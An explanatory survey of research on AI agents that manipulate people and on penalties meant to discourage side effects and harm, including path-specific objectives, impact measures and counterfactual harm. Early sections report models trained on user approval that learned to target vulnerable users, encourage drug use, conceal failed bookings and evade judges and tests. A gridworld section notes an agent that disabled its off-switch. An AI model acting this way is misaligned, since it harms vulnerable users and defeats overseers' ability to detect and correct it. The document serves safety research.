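Many people who ask a chatbot for help with an addiction would disapprove if it encouraged the addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the simulated therapy users into two groups. Vulnerable users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour, while independent users did not. The model had access to notes about each user's character. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and treated almost everyone else appropriately.

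*On targeted manipulation and deception when optimizing LLMs*, the researchers' blog post about the experiments, suggests that the number of vulnerable users may matter more than their share of all users. If so, a company with millions of users could have enough vulnerable ones for a model to learn from, even if they were a tiny minority.

The model could learn to identify vulnerable users even when the notes did not mention gullibility. In one variation, vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to use that difference to tell them apart. In another, both groups began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

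Targeting also makes the harm hard to find. If a model harmed every user in a vulnerable 2% and nobody else, an overseer who read 20 conversations chosen at random would have about a two-thirds chance of seeing nothing wrong. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not reveal the problem either, because the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same on those tests as before training.

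### Attempts to fix the training

Williams and colleagues mixed examples from standard safety training into each round. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting. But they improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so it looked safer than it was.

The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but none of the four versions was clearly best. In the booking setting, the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of booking instead. The judge could see the failed bookings, and its instructions named hidden errors as an example of deception, but it still missed much of this steering.

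The judge did better in the therapy setting, where it removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still behaved harmfully. The blog post offers a possible explanation. If slightly worse answers consistently get higher ratings than slightly better ones, the model may learn to favour worse answers and give some that are worse than any example it saw. Removing every clearly harmful example would then not be enough to prevent harmful behaviour.

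An overseer who reads the model's reasoning might not find an intention to manipulate. When the researchers asked a trained model to reason before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one test, the user's notes said that thousands of doctors were certain he would die painfully if he took methamphetamine. The model wrote that the doctors were wrong and recommended the drug. A few of its explanations openly mentioned exploiting the user. However, a model's written explanation may not reflect what produced its answer.

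### How much simulated users can show

These results depend on language models playing the part of people, and some of the settings were artificial. For example, the booking tool always failed, and simulated users who took up a harmful habit then rated the chatbot more highly. Williams and colleagues claim only that manipulation can emerge in plausible conditions, and they don't estimate how often it occurs. They cite supporting evidence from a lower-stakes setting, the experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training a model made real evaluators more likely to accept wrong answers.

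*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper from August 2026, cites two later studies that help fill this gap. One found that flattering models endorsed users more often than people judging the same situations did, and that users preferred and trusted those models. In the other, Sharma and colleagues examined real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and found some in which users' beliefs, values or actions became less aligned with reality. Users rated those conversations favourably. Real people's approval can therefore be as misleading as simulated users' approval. Neither study shows that training on approval caused the models' behaviour.

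### Tired overseers

An agent's score can also depend on its overseer's reactions. When a tired overseer approves work quickly, those approvals can train the agent to produce work that is easy to approve. The position paper argues that supervising agents wears down the attention that supervision needs.

Some evidence supports this. The paper cites studies in which people took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced programmers supervising coding agents assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. The evidence that repeated permission requests make people stop paying close attention comes partly from users' own accounts.

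The claim about training on tired approvals is supported by argument but not by experiment, though the results from Williams and colleagues make it more plausible. A model that can use a favourite colour to identify vulnerable users might also learn that requests sent late in the day get less scrutiny.

The paper proposes checking whether an agent's summaries become more confident or easier to skim as its overseer shows signs of fatigue. It also proposes planting known errors in the agent's work to see whether the overseer notices them. In the building case, someone could put an invented complaint among the week's letters. If she approved the work without mentioning it, her other approvals that week would be weak evidence that the neighbours had slept. Such monitoring can become workplace surveillance, and overseers may learn to do well on whatever it measures.

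### A diagram of the incentive

A designer can sometimes tell before training whether a penalty gives an agent a reason to manipulate people. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, do this with causal influence diagrams. These contain the agent's decision, its score and the other variables that matter, with arrows from causes to effects. The arrows never form a loop. For the neighbours, a simple diagram has two chains:

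assistant's choice → noise → lost sleep → annoyance → complaints → penalty

assistant's choice → annoyance → complaints → penalty

An agent has an incentive to control a variable if changing that variable could change its score. This can happen only if there is a route along the arrows from the agent's decision, through the variable, to the score. Such a route does not guarantee an incentive. For example, if the neighbours never complain, however annoyed they are, the assistant has no incentive to change how annoyed they are.

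Annoyance lies on both chains, so the assistant may have an incentive to control it. It may also have an incentive to control lost sleep, as the overseer wants. The test doesn't distinguish good incentives from bad ones, but the diagram shows where they differ. The assistant can make the neighbours less annoyed by letting them sleep, or it can reduce their annoyance directly.

If the penalty depended on a noise meter instead of complaints, people's annoyance would not affect it. The assistant would then have no reason to charm anyone, but it might have a reason to interfere with the meter.

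### Ignoring effects that work through people

Farquhar and colleagues propose changing the agent's objective so that it gains nothing by manipulating people. The designer first identifies a "delicate" state, meaning part of the world for which it is hard to write a good reward and which deliberate influence can easily damage. A person's political beliefs are one example. The designer then scores each action as if it had no effect on that state:

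1. Choose a default action, such as leaving people alone.
2. Predict what the delicate state would have been under the default.
3. Calculate the agent's score using its action's effects on everything else, but with the delicate state as predicted.

This is a path-specific objective, because it counts only the effects that travel along permitted paths in the diagram. If the designer can't predict how the delicate state would have developed, a cruder option is to hold it at its present value.

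Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a related remedy for the problem he had found in his earlier plan. The machine would judge outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at a different time. If it judged the drilling as the neighbours would have before it spoke to them, it would gain nothing by winning them over.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate their method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns it 1 point and the short way earns it 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. The agent loses no points for pushing the person into the river, so an ordinary agent does that, takes the short way and gets 10 points.

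Suppose the designer treats the person's position as delicate and holds it at "on the path" when calculating the score. Pushing the person no longer opens the short way in that calculation, so the plan earns nothing and the agent takes the long way for 1 point. The designer doesn't have to specify a penalty for pushing people into rivers. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent responds to the new situation and takes the short way, and its score gives it no reason to help the person out.

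The overseer must choose the delicate state more carefully in the neighbours' case. If she held their annoyance fixed, the assistant would get no credit for quiet work either, because quiet work reduces complaints by making people less annoyed. Instead, she should hold fixed how readily a neighbour complains after losing sleep. The table reuses the earlier figures, with a penalty of 10 points per complaint and charm in place of partial hiding.

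| Option | Cost of the option | Neighbours awake | Chance that each complains | Ordinary total | Total with readiness to complain held at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 5 | 60% | 30 | 30 |
| Charm the neighbours | 8 | 5 | 10% | 13 | 38 |
| Work quietly | 20 | 0 | 0% | 20 | 20 |

The assistant loses the fewest points under the ordinary penalty by charming the neighbours. Under the path-specific penalty, charming them loses it 8 points and no longer reduces the penalty, so it does best by working quietly.

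### What the method needs and leaves out

To calculate the 38 points, the overseer has to penalise the agent for three complaints when she can expect to receive only half a complaint. She therefore needs to know how many neighbours were awake, or at least how loud the drilling was and how people usually react to such noise. If she knew who had lost sleep, she could penalise the lost sleep directly. The method is most useful when she can measure the noise and has a reliable model of how people react when nobody has tried to influence them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that psychological states are hard to observe and that drawing the right diagram is difficult in real settings. For effects over more than one step, designers generally can't get the necessary figures from experiments alone, so they have to use simulations or make further assumptions.

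Choosing what counts as delicate is also a moral decision. If the neighbours' readiness to complain is held fixed, the assistant gets no credit for making them less angry, whether by a sincere apology or by flattery.

A path-specific objective also doesn't prevent accidental influence. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in a simulated article recommender, where users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. Treating the users' preferences as delicate slowed their drift but didn't stop it, and didn't meaningfully reduce the accuracy of the recommendations. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do damage.

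The building assistant might send the neighbours a friendly message every morning because it needs them to keep the stairwell clear. They could come to like the assistant, or wrongly conclude that such noise is normal, and complain less while still losing sleep. Under the new penalty, the assistant would gain nothing from the drop in complaints, but it would have no reason to avoid causing it.

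## How do impact measures penalise changes to the world?

A path-specific objective protects only what its designer has marked as delicate, so the designer has to know in advance what the agent could damage. Impact measures score how much an agent has changed the world. They are meant to work even if nobody has listed what is delicate or complained about damage. If builders working for the assistant crack a neighbour's ceiling while the neighbour is on holiday, the crack adds to the penalty on the day it appears.

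### Penalising change instead of listing harms

Amodei and colleagues illustrated the aim of impact measures with a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in its path, the robot will probably knock it over, because the reward doesn't depend on the vase. They doubted that anyone could list every such accident in advance, so they suggested one general penalty for unnecessary disruption.

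Penalising change might work for two reasons. People have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so an arbitrary change is more likely to make things worse than better. Unrelated tasks also share many side effects. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, so a penalty developed for one might suit the other. But a side effect that everyone likes doesn't need to be prevented, so Amodei and colleagues treat the penalty as a stand-in for what designers really want, which is an agent that doesn't harm other people's interests.

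Most impact measures since then have had the same general form:

total reward = task reward − weight × deviation from the baseline

The baseline is the state the designer compares the agent's effects with. The deviation measures how far the present state differs from it, and the weight sets how many points the agent loses for that difference. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the trade-off between reward and penalty with a vase and an omelette. An agent could save a little time by walking through a vase, but a moderate penalty outweighs that gain. Making an omelette means breaking eggs, but the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty. A strict ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette however large the reward.

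### Two conveyor belts

The simplest baseline is the starting state, which is the state of the world when the agent began. Krakovna and colleagues show a problem with this baseline in a small simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent's task is to reach a certain square, which it can do just as quickly without touching the dish. But the agent loses points if the customer eats, because the world can then never return to its starting state, so it takes the dish off the belt. This is interference, which means preventing changes that the agent did not cause and that nobody wanted it to stop. In the building case, the assistant could have a reason to stop a neighbour from redecorating her own flat.

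The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten anyway, so the agent no longer loses points for the meal. In a second simulated world, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase would have broken without the agent, so keeping it intact is a deviation from the baseline, and the agent loses points at every step. Suppose it loses 1 point per step and 15 steps remain. The agent loses 15 points if it leaves the vase in safety but only 2 or 3 if it puts the vase back on the belt. It has already collected its 50 points, so it puts the vase back and lets it break. Undoing a good result to return to the baseline is called offsetting.

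Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. It compares the present with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at its latest step only. The agent loses points once for rescuing the vase, when it earns the reward, and loses none for standing still afterwards or for the customer's meal.

A simple comparison with this baseline can miss delayed damage. When the agent puts a vase on the belt, nothing breaks at first, and by the time the vase breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing at that step. The designer can fix this by simulating the future twice, once with the vase on the belt and once without it, with the agent doing nothing further in either simulation. The difference between the two outcomes determines the penalty.

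However, doing nothing is not always harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. If the agent did nothing at any moment, the car would crash and spill any coffee inside. The agent therefore loses no points for spilling the coffee itself.

The stepwise baseline also removes the incentive for useful offsetting. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, by Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, discusses an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The simulation predicts this as soon as the door opens, so the agent loses points for the vase at that moment, and closing the door behind it does not restore them.

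Krakovna and other researchers later proposed permitting all offsetting but continuing to reward the agent for as long as its task remains complete, so that it would not undo its own work. Lindner and colleagues object that many tasks have no clear point of completion, and that an agent that keeps earning reward has a reason to resist being switched off. They consider offsetting an unsolved problem.

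### Counting the states an agent can still reach

The designer also needs a way to measure the deviation. She could check whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state, but then one broken vase costs as much as a hundred, and after the first the agent has no reason to spare the rest. Krakovna and colleagues instead proposed relative reachability, which averages the agent's losses over all the states it might want to reach:

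deviation = average over all states of (reachability from the baseline − reachability from the present state)

Any negative difference counts as zero. A state's reachability is 1 if the agent could eventually get to it and 0 if not. A discounted version gives lower values to states that take longer to reach, for example 0.99 for a state one step away and about 0.98 for one two steps away.

Krakovna and colleagues consider a world with two vases and four states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. The agent can break vases but not mend them. The table uses the undiscounted formula, with both vases intact as the baseline.

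| Present state | States the agent can still reach | States lost | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| One broken | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Both broken | 1 | 3 | 0.75 |

Breaking the second vase adds only 0.25 to the deviation, half as much as breaking the first. In a world with a hundred vases, each breakage halves the number of arrangements the agent can still reach. Ten broken vases give a deviation of 0.999, so breaking the other ninety adds less than 0.001. Relative reachability therefore distinguishes one broken vase from two much better than ten from a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people care more about. This could reduce the problem, but someone would have to choose the weights.

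### Counting the goals an agent can still pursue

Turner and colleagues' method, attainable utility preservation or AUP, uses goals instead of states. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which it never has to pursue. For each goal, the agent estimates the best score it could attain after a given action and after doing nothing:

penalty = sum over the auxiliary goals of |attainable score after acting − attainable score after doing nothing|

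total reward = task reward − weight × penalty ÷ sum of attainable scores after doing nothing

The vertical bars mean that increases and decreases both add to the penalty. The division keeps the penalty from growing just because the designer scored the auxiliary goals in larger units.

Here is a simplified calculation for the two vases, with three invented goals. A goal scores 1 if the agent has achieved it, 0.9 if it is one step away and 0 if it is out of reach.

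| Auxiliary goal | Score after doing nothing | Score after breaking vase 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have vase 1 intact | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Have vase 2 intact | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Have pieces of vase 1 for a mosaic | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 2.9 | 2 | 1.1 |

Dividing 1.1 by 2.9 gives 0.38. With Turner and colleagues' default weight of 0.67, the agent loses about a quarter of a point by breaking the vase.

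The goal of making a mosaic adds to the penalty even though breaking the vase makes that goal easier to achieve. Turner and colleagues count such increases in ability because an agent may face being switched off if it does nothing. If it escaped, for example by hiding in the factory, it would become better able to pursue almost every goal, and a penalty for decreases alone would not discourage this. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that counting increases can also discourage changes people want.

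The auxiliary goals don't have to match what people care about. Spilt paint hinders every goal that needs a clean floor, so an agent that protects its ability to pursue a few arbitrary goals may also protect the floor. In one of Turner and colleagues' tests, five randomly generated goals were enough.

Relative reachability depends on which states the agent can reach, and AUP depends on the agent's estimates of what it could achieve. Neither formula includes complaints, cries or ratings, so the building assistant would not escape a penalty merely because a neighbour never wrote her letter. This does not settle whether it could escape one by hiding the change itself.

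### Results in the gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested these choices on a simple learning agent in the sushi and vase worlds, and in a third world from "AI Safety Gridworlds" where a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can take the shortest route by pushing the box into a corner, where it is stuck permanently, or take a slightly longer route that keeps the box movable. The table gives the average performance over 20 runs with discounted relative reachability, where 1 is ideal behaviour and 0 is the behaviour the researchers wanted to avoid.

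| World | No penalty | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 | High | High |
| Vase | 0.98 | High | 0 | High |
| Box | 0 | High | High | High |

In the sushi and vase worlds, the agent did well without any penalty, so the penalty caused its bad behaviour. An impact measure with a poorly chosen baseline can therefore create a perverse incentive. The simpler measure, based on returning to the baseline state, scored 0 in the box world with every baseline. For each combination, the researchers chose the weight that gave the best performance on a score hidden from the agent, which a designer facing a new task would not have.

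Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds, a weight of 0.67 and 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals. "Yes" means the agent achieved the best outcome.

| Agent | Doesn't push a crate into a corner | Doesn't bump into a person | Leaves its off-switch working | Keeps a rescued vase safe | Lets a pallet reach a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
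| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, counting decreases only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, full version | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The full version could plan ahead with a perfect simulation of its world, but a version that learned without one disabled the off-switch. Turner and colleagues also expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and counted increases, so the table is better evidence for those two choices than for using goals instead of states.

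The test with a person is the most relevant to harm, but it is a special case. The person vanishes from the grid when the agent bumps into her, a permanent change much like a crate getting stuck in a corner. The result doesn't show how AUP would treat someone who was hurt and then recovered.

### A larger test

These grids had only dozens of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much larger simulated world, and noted that relative reachability and AUP needed further research before anyone could apply them to worlds of that kind. This world is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. The agent earns reward for creating or removing certain cells, and while doing so it can destroy fragile green patterns that don't affect its reward.

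Relative reachability was impractical here because it compares every pair of states, and SafeLife has billions of states. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied AUP with a single auxiliary goal. They trained a small network to compress views of the game into one number, and the auxiliary goal was to make that number high. The table compares the same learning algorithm with and without the AUP penalty.

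| Task | Reward with AUP | Side effects with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells | Higher | 28% of the level without a penalty |
| Create cells among more green patterns | Lower | 63% |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 111% of the level without a penalty | 39% |
| Remove cells | About the same | About 75% |

They also tried a crude penalty for any difference from the starting state. It prevented more side effects than AUP in two of the tasks where little changed by itself, but it earned less reward. When cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty wandered and usually earned no reward.

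The SafeLife results showed that AUP could work outside tiny grids. However, four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, which surprised the researchers, and performance varied with the randomly generated levels. The researchers also tested the agents on the same levels they had trained on. All these experiments used small agents that learned one game from scratch, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

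### Recent work on language-model agents

A language model that manages someone's email has no list of states to average over. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) traces the study of side effects back to relative reachability, and observes that recent researchers have mostly measured the side effects of such agents instead of penalising those effects during training.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, the agent did something unauthorised, such as changing the wrong item or contacting the wrong person. The rate was 38.8% for ambiguous requests. It was 12.8% among runs that achieved the user's goal, and a score based on completed tasks would have missed those cases. The test uses fixed rules about what the user authorised in each task. These rules are much easier to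 check than a general measure of change, but someone has to write them.

*HarvestBench* (2026) also specifies the harm in advance. It tests whether a model will pay a stated price to avoid driving over an animal. Every model drove over wild animals more often than farm animals. A general measure of change would not single out animals.

Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over its future. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising it, but saw that an agent might then destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later. The measure can also miss the size of an effect, since a button that cuts power to a million homes gives the agent only one yes-or-no choice. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) returns to the measure, but uses it to evaluate agents, not to penalise them.

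Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, come closest to applying an impact measure to a language-model agent. They keep AUP's formula but replace the agent's estimates with scores from a panel of overseers:

penalty = sum over the overseers of |score for the action − score for a cautious baseline action|

One test of an impact measure used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how useful each available action was. Five overseers running on a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the actions for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The baseline was the action with the fewest ethical violations, and the agent chose the action whose usefulness rating minus the weighted penalty was highest.

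The method also adjusts the weight as the agent works:

new weight = old weight + step size × (observed loss − target)

In these games, the loss was the number of violations the agent could have avoided. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.1, one avoidable violation raises the weight by 0.09, and a step with no avoidable violations lowers it by 0.01. The results below come from ten runs of 100 steps in one game.

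| Rule for choosing actions | Violation rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness only | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |

The rewards varied so much between runs that the small differences between them mean little, but the violation rates stayed fairly close to their targets. In a separate code-editing test, weaker overseers also kept a stronger agent near the target, though it solved fewer problems.

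This version gives up part of what made impact measures attractive, because the penalty depends on what the overseers believe about an action and the weight depends on observed violations, which are harm signals. If nobody detects a violation, the weight falls as if none had occurred. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that in many real settings the information about losses would be sparse or come from a fallible judge. They also say the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, because it controls an average rate.

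### Large changes without harm, and harm without lasting change

Lindner and colleagues use the example of a chemical plant to show that the amount of change can be a poor guide to harm. An AI agent chooses which reaction the plant uses, and loses points for the mass of waste it releases. One reaction produces a little toxic waste, while another produces a larger amount of harmless waste, such as oxygen. The penalty favours the toxic reaction. Increasing the penalty's weight would eventually make the agent shut the plant down, but no choice of weight would make it prefer the reaction with harmless waste. The same kind of penalty would discourage the agent from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so at no cost.

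A designer can respond by choosing auxiliary goals or weighting states to reflect what people value. Turner and colleagues imagine training an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make things with factory equipment, and using those three goals in the penalty for a more ambitious task. The agent would then be sensitive to effects on vases, cleanliness or equipment. This is less work than listing every accident, but the designer still has to anticipate what matters. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the weights from human feedback, which would make the penalty depend partly on what people notice and report.

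Brief distress causes the opposite problem, because it can be serious yet leave every state reachable. Suppose a world has two states, one where a neighbour is calm and one where the neighbour is distressed, and the assistant can switch between them in one step by starting or stopping the drill. Under undiscounted relative reachability, drilling incurs no penalty. With a discount of 0.99, calm becomes slightly harder to reach, and the deviation is 0.005. Breaking one of the two vases with the same discount gives a deviation of about 0.5, which is about a hundred times as large. The deviation for distress would be the same whether the neighbour was mildly irritated or in agony.

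The designer could include the past in her description of the world, so that "the neighbour slept badly on Monday" becomes a permanent fact. A bad night would then be irreversible, but so would everything else the agent did, even saying good morning. She would therefore have to choose which facts about the past to include, which is close to listing harms.

The formulas also measure the agent's losses when they should measure those of the people it affects. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* makes this point about AUP, which protects the agent's own options rather than protecting the recipient of its actions from harm. Protecting one often protects the other, since a broken vase is lost to everybody. But an agent that doesn't need sleep can keep a street awake without becoming less able to pursue its goals.

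### Choosing the weight

Too high a penalty weight can stop an agent from doing its job. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the run, after which the agent could pursue none of its auxiliary goals. The scaled penalty for finishing was therefore 1 before weighting, so the agent received 1 minus the weight. At a weight of 0.67 it still gained 0.33 points, but at weights above 1 it never finished. In SafeLife, agents stopped moving when the weight was too high.

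Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high penalty weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues reply that the range of weights that are both safe and useful may be very narrow, so a designer who lowers the weight in fixed steps could go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage.

That range may not exist in a world where small actions have large and unpredictable consequences. Walking about can eventually change the weather, so a penalty for every difference from the baseline would discourage all movement, and a weight low enough to allow movement might also allow real damage. The designer can describe the world more coarsely to leave out such details. Another suggestion is to compare how likely each outcome is with and without the agent's action, rather than compare two exact predictions. A storm that was equally likely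 either way would then add nothing to the agent's penalty. Lindner and colleagues knew of no impact measure that did this in practice.

"An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal" replaces the trade-off with an order of priority. Its agent first rules out actions whose effect on the recipient is unacceptable, then pursues its own objective using the actions that remain. No reward for finishing the job can outweigh unacceptable harm, but the designer needs a test of what is acceptable for the recipient, and a measure of change does not provide one.

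## How can harm itself be defined for a penalty?

A penalty on harm has to compare a person's situation with some alternative. Under the most widely accepted definition of harm, the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms someone if she would have been better off had the agent not done it. Comparing a neighbour's sleep before and after the drilling began would not work, because other things can change at the same time. If a heatwave arrived in the same week, she might have slept badly anyway. If her baby had just stopped waking at night, she might sleep better than before but still worse than she would have without the drill.

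This account compares how well off a person is, whereas impact measures compare states of the world or the agent's own options. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turned this account into a formula that an AI system could use when choosing what to do.

### Replaying the same night

The formula needs a structural causal model. This is a set of variables with a rule for each one, which calculates its value from its direct causes and from background factors that the model does not explain. Suppose a neighbour sleeps eight hours on a cool night, but drilling costs her three of them if she is a light sleeper. Drilling and hours of sleep are variables, and being a light sleeper is a background factor. One cool night the assistant's builders drill and she sleeps five hours. To find out how she would have slept without the drill, the overseer does the following:

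1. She works out the background factors from what happened. The neighbour must be a light sleeper.
2. She changes the action in the model, from drilling to no drilling.
3. She recalculates the outcome with the same background factors, and gets eight hours.

The neighbour therefore lost three hours because of the drilling. If several sets of background factors could explain the night, the overseer averages over them, weighting each by its probability. A fully specified model is enough to answer such questions, as *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, but someone has to specify it first.

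### A formula for harm

Richens and colleagues compare an action with a default action that the designer chooses. For a medicine, the default might be no treatment, and for a negligent doctor it might be the standard treatment. Utility is a number that represents how well off the person is.

harm = average of: utility under the default − utility of what happened, or zero if that is negative

The average covers everything that might have happened under the default, given what did happen. Benefit is the same calculation with the two utilities swapped. The two quantities are related as follows:

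average utility of the action − average utility of the default = expected benefit − expected harm

An agent that maximises average utility will therefore accept one more unit of harm for one more unit of benefit. Richens and colleagues make it more careful by subtracting harm a second time, with a weight:

score = utility − weight × harm

At a weight of 1, the agent needs more than two units of extra benefit to justify one unit of extra harm.

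Their main example compares two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% but kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. The reaction is equally common among patients who would have recovered untreated and those who would not. The table counts each survivor as one point.

| Per 100 patients | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
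|---|---|---|---|
| Survive | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Survive only because of the treatment (benefit) | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have died untreated | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Die, but would have survived untreated (harm) | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Score at a weight of 1 | 50 | 80 | 70 |
| Score at a weight of 3 | 50 | 80 | 50 |

Each treatment saves 30 more patients than it loses, so comparing survival rates does not distinguish them. The harm-averse score favours treatment 1, because treatment 2 kills ten people who would have lived.

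A designer could get the same choice by deducting extra points for every death after treatment 2. Richens and colleagues prove that such a fix can't be reliable. Under mild conditions, any score that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome can be made to favour a needlessly harmful action by some change in the environment, even if the agent retrains afterwards. Two environments can have the same death rate for every treatment while different people die, and a score based on outcomes is the same in both. The proof also covers scores learned from human feedback, so it applies to penalties for complaints. It shows that a damaging change exists, but not that one is likely.

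Harm aversion also differs from ordinary caution. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects an average return of $100, with large swings. Her AI assistant can multiply her stake by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant penalised for variable returns never makes the trade, however large the penalty, and cancels the investment once the penalty is large enough. It treats the market's swings as if it had caused them. A harm-averse assistant makes the trade when the weight on harm is above about 12 and multiplies her stake by 20 when the weight is lower.

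The same distinction can remove the incentive for avoidance. The tenants' adviser refused fragile tenants because 20% of them would lose their homes even with its help. If its help never causes an eviction, those tenants would have lost their homes without it too. The adviser therefore loses no points for these evictions when the default is "no help". It still gets its point for each tenant it helps, so it scores highest by helping everyone.

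### The drug-dose experiment

Richens and colleagues applied their formula to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used an existing model, fitted to randomised trial data, that predicts how much a given daily dose improves patients' symptoms. The default was no drug, so harm meant worse symptoms than the patient would have had without it.

The dose with the greatest average improvement was 19.3 mg a day. When harm was given a weight of 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Near 19.3 mg, small gains in average improvement came with large increases in harm. Choosing a lower dose could halve the expected harm while reducing improvement by 0.2%, or cut the harm by 90% while reducing improvement by 2%.

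With the parameters that Richens and colleagues list, the formula gives an expected harm of about 0.005 points on the symptom scale at 19.3 mg, against an average improvement of about 10 points. Because the harm was so small, the weight had to be very large to change the dose noticeably. The calculation leaves out side effects, and nobody gave patients the lower dose to test the prediction. If the model is right, the calculation shows that the formula can change a realistic decision with little loss of benefit.

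### Harm as causing a bad outcome

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, define harm through causation. They use a default utility, a level of wellbeing that the person could reasonably expect, in place of a default action. An action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- She ends up below the default utility.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

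This causal account differs most clearly from the simple counterfactual one in cases of preemption, where a second cause would have done the same damage. In an example discussed by Beckers and colleagues, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later his body is hit by a cannonball that would have killed him. He would have died even without the heart attack, so under the simple account the heart attack did not harm him. Beckers and colleagues use a definition of causation that lets them hold some actual facts fixed, including the fact that the cannonball did not kill Batman, since he was already dead. With that fact held fixed, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack harmed him.

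Richens and colleagues reach the same verdict with a path-specific version of their formula, which ignores effects that run through the second cause. Beckers and colleagues object that choosing the paths gives the modeller too much freedom to get the desired answer. Richens and colleagues reply that holding facts fixed can lead to blaming people who made no difference. They imagine an officer who doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier, whom an enemy sniper then shoots. Had the officer tried, a different sniper would have shot the soldier. Under the causal account, which holds fixed that this other sniper did not fire, the officer's inaction harmed the soldier, even though the soldier would have died either way.

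Preemption matters for penalties because agents could exploit it. Suppose two assistants on one street both drill at six, and either drill alone would wake everyone. Neither assistant loses points under the simple formula, because the other's drill would wake everyone anyway.

The accounts treat failure to help in similar ways. If Batman considers giving his golf clubs to Robin and then keeps them, Robin is worse off than he might have been, but few people would say that Batman harmed him. Richens and colleagues avoid this verdict by making "not giving" the default action, and Beckers and colleagues by setting the default utility at having no clubs. Under both accounts, the verdict can change with the circumstances. A shop assistant who withholds clubs that a customer has paid for harms the customer. Beckers and colleagues also say that a diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United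 States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects them.

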